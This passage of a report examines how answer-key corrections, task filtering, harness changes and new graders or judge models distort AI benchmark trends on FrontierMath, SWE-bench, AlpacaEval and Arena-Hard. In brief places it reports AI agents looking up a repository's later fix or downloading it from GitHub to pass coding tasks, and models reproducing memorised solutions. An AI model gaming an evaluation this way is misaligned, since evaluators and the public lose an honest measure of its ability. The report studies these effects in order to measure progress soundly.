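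The real error rate was much higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced version 2 and put the share of problems with errors at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3 (43% of the problems in those tiers), and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4 (38%).

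Some of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 were probably just faulty. This undermines how Epoch AI had proposed to interpret future gains, with a higher score on problems some model had already solved meaning better reliability, and solving new ones being a more meaningful advance. After a correction, a model can be credited with solving a new problem for the same answer it gave before.

#### When stored answers are enough

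An earlier, smaller correction involved two kinds of flaw, only one of which required re-running models. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one problem was faulty, so Epoch AI could re-mark the stored answers, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other problem's statement was wrong, so the stored answers were to a different question and models had to try the corrected problem. Epoch AI re-ran only models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

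Each of the 48 private problems was worth 2.1 points, so those two models gained 4.2 points and the other three gained 2.1. A model below the 10% cutoff could have missed out on at most 2.1 points from the second correction. Since most of the stronger models also failed the corrected problem, the cutoff probably changed few scores, if any. But one problem can decide which model holds the record. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro took the lead in October 2025 by solving six problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

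Maintainers can sometimes choose whether to correct a question or its answer key. Epoch AI also found an error in the wording of a public FrontierMath problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but the key contained the answer to the problem its author had intended. Epoch AI corrected the wording and left the old scores unchanged, since the public problems are only for illustration. It could instead have kept the wording and changed the key, which would have let it re-mark every stored answer, including those of withdrawn models. But a misworded problem may be much easier or harder than the intended one.

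When a reworded item requires a re-run, every model needs to take it, including those that answered the old version correctly. If maintainers re-run only the failures, scores can only rise, and some of the increase will be due to chance.

#### Which models have scores on both versions

Epoch AI re-scored only some of the older models on version 2 of FrontierMath. According to its announcements, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, it added scores for "a selection of notable models", including recent Claude Opus models, and planned to add Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models later. Epoch AI says that scores rose across the board and that the ranking stayed similar. It keeps the old results on a separate page, so readers can see which version a score belongs to.

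The size of the rise is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. That explanation seems too simple, because only 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected. The old score is 17 of 48 problems, and the new one is about 29 of the 41 remaining private problems. If GPT-5.5's marks on the uncorrected problems had stayed the same, it could have reached 29 only by keeping all 17 earlier solutions and adding all 12 corrected problems.

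That is possible but unlikely. GPT-5.5 had solved at most 17 of the 29 unchanged problems, or 59%. At that rate it would solve about 7 of the 12 corrected ones, for a total of 24 of 41, also 59%. The remaining 14 points or so may come from chance or different run settings. With so few problems, the standard error of each score is about 7 points.

The same arithmetic can put an upper limit on the error for a model that nobody re-runs. The January correction raised GPT-5 Pro's score from six problems to seven, or 15%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2, which is 40 of 41 problems. Comparing these scores directly gives a rise of 83 points in less than a year. If GPT-5 Pro had kept its seven and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 19 of 41, or 46%. Even then, the rise would be 51 points. Part of that may come from differences in tools and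 effort, but the corrections alone cannot explain the saturation of Tier 4.

The old series also had a break unrelated to the answer key. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write per problem, tenfold. It says it then re-ran some recent, high-performing models. In an earlier trial with the larger budget, GPT-5 had scored 29% on Tiers 1–3, up from 25%. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so some of that rise must have been chance.

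### Auditing only what the newest model fails

Reading the newest model's failures is an efficient way to find faulty items, and OpenAI used a version of this method when it audited coding tasks. But the method finds only the flaws that lowered that model's score, because nobody checks the items where the model got credit for a wrong answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. Eighty are sound, 10 mark correct answers wrong, and 10 mark every answer correct. The new model can solve 80% of each kind, and the old model 50%. The new model gets 64 marks from the sound items, none from those that mark correct answers wrong, and 10 from those that mark every answer correct, for a published score of 74. The old model gets 40 + 0 + 10 = 50.

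If reviewers audit every item, they repair all 20 flawed ones and get the true scores, 80 for the new model and 50 for the old one. If they audit only the new model's failures, they check 26 items: the 16 sound ones it could not solve and the 10 flawed ones that reject right answers. They repair those 10, but the other 10 flawed items still give both models free marks. The new model then scores 82 (80% of 90, plus 10) and the old one 55 (50% of 90, plus 10).

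| Scores used | New model | Old model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| Full audit, both re-scored | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Audit of new model's failures, both re-scored | 82 | 55 | 27 |
| Same audit, only new model re-scored | 82 | 50 | 32 |

In general, let r be the share of items that reject right answers, a the share that accept anything, and p(A) and p(B) the true accuracies of the old and new models. A model's published score is (1 − r − a)p + a. After the one-sided audit it is (1 − a)p + a, which is too high by a(1 − p). That is 2 points for the new model here and 5 for the old one, because a weaker model gets more of its free marks on items it could not have solved. If analysts re-score both, the measured gain is

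(1 − a)[p(B) − p(A)],

so it is too small. If they re-score only the new model, the gain also includes r × p(A), the marks that the old model should have recovered. The stale comparison overstates progress whenever r × p(A) is larger than a[p(B) − p(A)]. Here these are 5 and 3 points, which gives the excess of 2. Without any overly generous items, the whole 5 points would be excess.

Reviewers may also miss a wrong key when the new model's own answer is wrong, because nothing prompts them to doubt the key. They would then repair only 8 of the 10 items that reject right answers. The new model would still score 82 and lose no marks, since it got the other two items wrong. The old model would solve half of the repaired items on average and score 54, but it might also have answered the other two correctly, and only a review of its own answers could restore those marks.

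An audit like the one for GSM8K-Platinum, which reviews questions where any of several models disagrees with the answer key, reduces this problem but still misses wrong keys that all the models match. Reviewers can look for the remaining flaws by also checking a random sample of credited answers. In the example, 10 of the new model's 74 credited answers are to questions that accept any answer. A sample of 20 would include two or three of these on average and would miss all 10 about 3% of the time.

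## Filtered subsets and replacement benchmarks: the SWE-bench series

Programming benchmarks grade answers with hidden tests, which can also reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. SWE-bench, the best-known programming benchmark, measures whether a model can fix reported problems in real software. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected a subset with fewer flawed tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when releasing models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. A trend in coding ability since 2023 may therefore combine scores from three different sets of tasks.

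### How SWE-bench tasks work

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase. They collected about 90,000 of these from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

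The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs fail-to-pass tests, which check the fix, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

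Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the code must give a warning that the setting is going away, in the exact words that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. A model could fix the problem sensibly and still almost certainly fail.

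### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified tasks

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, chosen at random. Three developers independently reviewed each task, judging whether the issue was clear enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They rated both on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant a severe problem. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a task.

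The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other major flaws ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Both results used Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tried, so the score doubled with no change to the model or scaffold. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 17-point difference.

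Joining scores on the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified into one series would be badly misleading, because it would show a rise of 13 percentage points in eight days. On 5 August 2024, the best systems on the public leaderboard had solved 20% of the original tasks. On 13 August, OpenAI published a score of 33.2% on the Verified subset for a version of GPT-4o that was already three months old.

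### Were the removed tasks impossible or just hard?

SWE-bench Verified could raise scores by removing impossible tasks, which makes the scores more accurate, or by removing hard ones, which only makes the test easier. To distinguish these effects, OpenAI used developers' estimates of how long each fix would take. The developers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take under an hour, compared with 91% of the Verified tasks, so the new set did contain a larger share of quick fixes. If that were the whole explanation, scores within each difficulty category would have stayed the same, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest categories, which contain most of the tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 tasks chosen partly for being easier, scores within each category had apparently not changed.

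A rough calculation supports OpenAI's argument. If GPT-4o solved none of the tasks that take over an hour, it must have solved 20.6% of the shorter ones to reach 16% overall. At the same rate it would have scored 18.7% on Verified, where 91% of the tasks are short. The smaller share of long tasks therefore explains at most about 3 of the 17 points, although a shift within the short tasks towards those under 15 minutes could explain some of the rest.

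Still, the removed tasks were not all impossible. If GPT-4o had failed all of them, its 16% score would mean it solved about half of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review. It solved only a third of those, so it must have solved about 8% of the removed tasks. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous. Some of the removed tasks may have been hard because the issue was vague, but the time estimates would not reflect this because the developers who made them assumed the task had no flaws.

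A filter like this also steepens a trend. If models fail every removed task, filtering divides each score, and each gain from one model to another, by the share of tasks kept. GPT-4o's score rose by a factor of 2.1, or 17 points. The same factor would have added only 2 points to Claude 2's score. Scores on SWE-bench Lite spread out in a similar way. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8% on the full benchmark and 4.3% on Lite, while the top scores in August 2024 were 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite, possibly from different systems.

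Selecting tasks has one advantage for measuring trends. The 500 tasks kept their wording and tests, so an analyst who has an old model's result on each task can recompute its score on the subset. OpenAI also published the developers' ratings, so analysts can try a looser filter. The main complication is that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team introduced a more reliable harness at the same time, so some of the old results may reflect faults in the earlier setup.

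### Different tests under the name Verified

OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% on the full set, if it failed all the missing tasks, to 76.2%, if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller. On one public leaderboard, leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks would lower GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

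The harness makes a much bigger difference. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% with Agentless. That gap is more than half as large as the increase in score from the original tasks to the Verified ones. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, but Brand and Denain got 33% with their own tools, partly because some models often failed to call the tools correctly.

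Epoch AI's own series has a break in February 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, computing environment and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed all earlier results from its default chart, which avoids a false jump but leaves fewer old models on the trend line. The SWE-bench website instead has one leaderboard for coding systems of every kind and another for models that all use the same simple harness.

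### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By early 2026, the record on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem the engineers found.

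They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the issue never mentioned. One test for pylint, a Python code checker, imports a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that solves the problem fails if it gives the function any other name. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One of these issues describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all of them. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

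Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of only 5 to 10% eight months earlier. They started from 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's sample was larger because it included tasks that o3 solved some of the time, and its reviewers found flaws more often. Both audits concentrated on failures, so they provide little evidence about tests that accept incorrect solutions.

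Models can pass some of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called flawed, so those tasks don't limit scores to 84%. Anthropic reportedly measured about 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A model with that score fails only about 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82. It might do so by guessing what the project's developers would have done, or by remembering what they did.

OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized parts of the solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each Verified task, for up to 15 turns, to test how much they could reproduce. Given a short piece of one task description, GPT-5.2 wrote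 out the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix from the task's ID alone.

These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but not how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The effect is probably largest on the flawed tasks, where a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject a valid solution written without that knowledge. Newer models may therefore score higher on those tasks without being better at programming.

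### SWE-Bench Pro repaired its tasks

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases and released 731 of them. The tasks are much larger than those in Verified. The average solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines. The public tasks cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

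Deng and colleagues had experts rewrite the descriptions of unclear tasks and add a list of requirements, whereas OpenAI discarded such tasks. The experts also listed any function names the tests expected, which would have prevented the "get_annotation" problem. In a trial with tight limits on turns and cost, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without.

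Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that would reject valid solutions without the additions. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the additions also specify some details that a programmer would normally have to decide. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements specify the name of the function to write, when the program should turn to Google Books and what it should do if a search finds several books.

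Repairing unclear tasks preserves more of the range of real programming work than keeping only the clear ones, but evaluators must then rerun older models on the reworded tasks.

### How much of the rise on Pro came from the harness

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from very different setups. The first matches the score Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. According to The Decoder, the second is Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5.

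The turn and cost limits lowered the early scores substantially. Scale Labs' public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives results with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% under the tighter limits and 41.8% under the looser ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, overtaking GPT-5. If the series starts from GPT-5's 41.8%, the rise to 80.3% is 38.5 points instead of 57. About a third of the reported progress therefore comes from the tighter limits on the earlier model and, to a small extent, its reasoning effort.

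Using one harness for every model would remove this kind of break, but the choice of harness still affects the slope. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested models with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and also tested OpenAI's models with Codex, the company's own coding tool. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with Codex and GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher, so the measured gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is about 21 points larger with Terminus-2. Both comparisons are fair in that each keeps the harness fixed. The newer model is presumably better at working without specialised tools, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than the Terminus-2 scores alone suggest.

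CAIS also found that agents could look up the answer. Some searched the project's stored history for the later fix, and others could download the repaired code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked the site, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answer. In a harness without these protections, a model can get credit for copying the fix.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

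OpenAI audited the public part of Pro in July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and their judgments identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

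Many of the faults, such as tests that demanded unstated details and descriptions that omitted requirements, had also appeared in Verified. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. This audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The disagreement matters for trends because tests that check too little raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them.

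Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either of its 2026 audits. In 2024 it released the ratings for every task the developers reviewed. Without the verdicts, outsiders cannot recompute the scores of old and new models on the sound tasks alone, even if they have each model's result on every task.

### What a score of 80% can mean

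Claude Fable 5 solved 587 of the 731 tasks, or 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the working ones would score at most about 70%, so Claude Fable 5 must have passed some broken tasks.

The generous tests cannot account for all of this. A model that solved every sound task, passed every task whose main fault is a generous test and failed all the other broken ones would pass 531 + 30 = 561 tasks (76.7%) by the agent-assisted review, or 482 + 69 = 551 (75.4%) by the engineers' count. Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 26 of the other broken tasks on the first count and at least 36 on the second. OpenAI's reviewers considered those tasks unfair or misleading for some other reason. As with Verified, the model may have guessed the missing details or remembered them. Ganhotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have added warnings about memorisation to their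 Pro scores.

The published totals also put bounds on how many sound tasks a model solved. The number is lowest if the model passed every broken task and highest if it passed as few of them as possible. Both bounds count every task outside the broken group as sound, although reviewers looked closely only at the 286 that the filter had flagged.

| Reported score | Sound tasks solved, agent-assisted review | Sound tasks solved, engineers' review |
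|---|---|---|
| 23.3% (GPT-5, tight limits) | 0–32% | 0–35% |
| 41.8% (GPT-5, loose limits) | 20–57% | 12–63% |
| 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) | 73–100% | 70–100% |

Even in the worst case, the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% includes a gain of at least 35 points on sound tasks. Using GPT-5's score under the loose limits, this minimum falls to 15 points based on the agent-assisted review and 7 based on the engineers' review. The true gain is very likely larger, since the worst case requires GPT-5 to fail every broken task and Claude Fable 5 to pass every one. The totals alone are not enough to determine how much larger it is.

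### Would the projects accept the patches?

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than software projects apply. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR's main analysis counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

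The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, without being told which these were. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

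The evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Combining METR's adjusted and unadjusted results gives a rise of about 28 points a year in test scores and about 18 in adjusted acceptance. But when METR included only models that set a record when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance appeared to rise faster than the test score. The tests clearly overstate how many patches a project would accept, but five models are too few to establish that they also overstate how fast models improve.

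METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer could revise a rejected patch. It also found little sign of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found an acceptable one for only one task. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's finding that 82 of 138 tasks were flawed. OpenAI chose tasks where a strong model struggled and asked whether the tests could reject a valid solution, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to accept.

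Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade patches directly by the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses rubrics that cover correctness, design and thoroughness, and a patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published scores for the same six models on this version and the previous one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change |
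|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Cognition introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria together, so readers cannot tell from these scores which caused the drop. Relying on a single bridge model to convert old scores would also be risky. An analyst who had both scores only for Claude Opus 5.5, and subtracted its 9.1-point drop from every other old score, would estimate SWE-2's score on the new version at 40.9%, which is 17 points too high.

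## Replaced answer checkers, judge models and rubrics

Maintainers replace a grader because it makes mistakes or because it assesses the wrong thing. Either change gives the same answers different scores. If the old grader was only inaccurate, the old and new scores estimate the same quantity, and an analyst can correct both to bring them closer to its true value. If the standard has changed, the new scores measure something different and begin a new series.

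### Better marking or a different standard

Let p₁ be the share of a model's answers that meet the old criterion when someone applies it perfectly, and q₁ the score that the old grader gives. Let p₂ and q₂ be the same quantities for the new criterion and the new grader. The version break for that model is then

q₂ − q₁ = [(q₂ − p₂) − (q₁ − p₁)] + [p₂ − p₁].

The first bracket is the change in the grader's error, and the second is the change in the criterion. Suppose a model answers 70% of the problems correctly, but only 60% both correctly and in the required format. An old checker that requires the format scores it at 55%, and a new one that ignores the format scores it at 69%. Of the 14-point break, 4 points come from fewer marking errors and 10 from dropping the format rule. Human checking can remove the 4 points but not the 10, however many answers people check.

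The two are often hard to separate because maintainers rarely write down exactly what should count. METR, for example, has had to decide whether a run counts as a success if the agent cheated.

### Hugging Face's new mathematics checker

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared such models on several benchmarks. One was MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. The prompt began with five worked examples, each ending with a sentence that gave the final answer in a fixed form. The old checker looked for a sentence of that form in the model's response, extracted the answer, converted it to a symbolic expression with the algebra library SymPy and compared the result with the answer key.

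Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that correct answers could fail when the checker extracted them, parsed them or compared them with the key. The checker found no answer if a model ended with "So it's 1/9" or put its answer in a LaTeX box. It could not parse intervals, matrices or percent signs, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. In the comparison, it rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3 and "k = 1" as a match for 1.

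In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced this checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The models got credit for 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets or matrices, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these topics.

Score changes varied widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and Qwen derivatives took most of the places below them. On the overall leaderboard, which averages several benchmarks, the top four models kept their positions, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

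Adding the average correction of 4.66 points to every old score would therefore have been a poor substitute for re-evaluation. Suppose an older model scored 20% with the old checker and a newer Qwen model scored 15%. The average correction would give them 24.7% and 19.7%, still an apparent decline. But if re-evaluation raised the older model's score by the average amount and doubled the Qwen model's score, they would have 24.7% and 30%, a gain.

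Some of this change corrected bad marking, such as rejecting 0.333333 or failing to read a matrix. It is less clear that answers without the final sentence were marked wrongly, because the prompt had shown the models how to end their answers. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked about Qwen's low mathematics scores, and the maintainers replied that these models did not follow the format in the examples. If following the format counts, many of the old marks were right. Hugging Face later argued that the format should not matter when measuring how good a model is at mathematics, which is reasonable but a different criterion.

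An analyst with the full responses could separate the effect of better marking from that of accepting other formats by marking the responses a third time, with the old rule for finding the final answer and the new rules for reading and comparing it. The rise from the old score to this intermediate one would come mostly from better marking, and the rest mostly from accepting other formats.

Hugging Face had made a smaller repair to the same leaderboard, re-running about 150 models after it found a bug that had lowered their GSM8K scores. A user noticed the scores rising before the work was finished and asked why in *About GSM8K Scores*, a discussion Weyaxi started. A copy of the leaderboard made during the re-runs would have mixed repaired and unrepaired scores under one heading.

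### AlpacaEval's new judge and baseline

AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions and has no answer key. A judge model compares the tested model's answer to each of 805 instructions with the answer from a fixed baseline model. The score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the tested model's answer.

According to its documentation, AlpacaEval moved to version 2.0 on 3 January 2024 and changed four things at once. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the judge and the much weaker text-davinci-003 as the baseline. A new prompt limited the judge's output to a single token. The score now used the judge's probability of preferring each answer, whereas version 1 counted each comparison as a win or a loss. On 12 March 2024, the maintainers also made length-controlled win rates the default, to stop models from raising their scores by writing longer answers.

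The maintainers marked important models under both versions and kept both leaderboards. Two models show how far the scores moved.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Difference | 68.8 points | 21.0 points | 32.2 points |

Most of the drop must come from the stronger baseline, since GPT-4 Turbo is much harder to beat than text-davinci-003. But the new judge and the new way of counting its preferences probably also changed the scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for paired comparisons, a new baseline divides every model's odds of winning by the same factor. GPT-4's odds fell by a factor of about 66 and Alpaca 7B's by about 14. If the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right here, the other changes affected the two models' scores by different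 amounts.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the scoring formula in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length difference to zero and computed the predicted win rate. This required no new answers or judgments, so they could recompute the scores of more than 120 models from stored data.

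The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%. A system that picked the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Mistral model fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. This system was 12.8 points ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 before the change and 5.3 points behind it afterwards, so whether the chart shows an open model overtaking the original GPT-4 depends on the formula.

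Dubois and colleagues present length control as removing a bias, and they have some evidence for this. The rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). But human annotators in AlpacaEval's own data also preferred the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 68% for the version 1 judge. Setting the effect of length to zero removes more than the judge's extra preference for length, so the length-controlled score measures something slightly different from what people prefer.

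Judges can rank models in the same order but disagree about how far apart they are. Dubois and colleagues had three judges mark the same models against the same baseline, and all three produced the same ranking. Claude 3 Opus scored 21.1 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 26.6 points above it when judging its own answers, and 18.6 points above it with Mistral Large as judge. The gap between the June 2023 GPT-4 and Mistral Large ranged from 2.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge to 11.2 with Mistral Large judging its own answers. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that changing the judge doesn't affect the slope of a trend.

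### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard also compares models with a baseline, on 500 harder prompts. In November 2024 its maintainers, LMArena, published a ranking with style control, which adjusts statistically for features such as length. With style control, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 86.4 and OpenAI's o1-mini fourth with 79.3. Without it, in the averages from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, o1-mini is first of 72 models and that version of Claude is fifth. The June 2024 version is tenth without the adjustment and second with it. The two rankings use different scales, so their scores are not comparable.

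Scores from version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto can't be compared with earlier ones. This version has 500 new prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. The baseline is o3-mini. Because the prompts are new, older models have to be retested.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested the effect of choosing between those judges by keeping the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts fixed and changing only the judging. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.18 points, but the result (win, loss or tie) changed on 38.3% of the prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the score fell by 3.97 points and 35.0% of the results changed.

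Much of this is noise. When Yorke ran the same version of GPT-4.1 three times in one day with identical instructions and the temperature at zero, an average of 21.2% of the results changed between runs. The score moved by about a point because the changes nearly cancelled out, but that still moved GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back to 11th among 28 models. A new judge therefore affects a trend in average scores much less than any conclusion about particular prompts, but a change of a few places in the ranking means little.

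Yorke also changed the criteria while keeping GPT-4.1 as the judge. Instructions that put accuracy ahead of helpfulness changed 26.9% of the results, 6.7 percentage points more than repeat runs would explain, but barely moved the score. Asking for a verdict without reasoning looks like a change of output format, but it lowered the score by 4.09 points, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. That setup also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

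### Successive versions of the same judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether a newer judge is stricter, as maintainers often assume. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, from an existing dataset based on conference submissions. The results below come from 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Turnover is the share of the best-rated 30% that changed with the new version.

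| Change of judge | Average shift in score | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond that of repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

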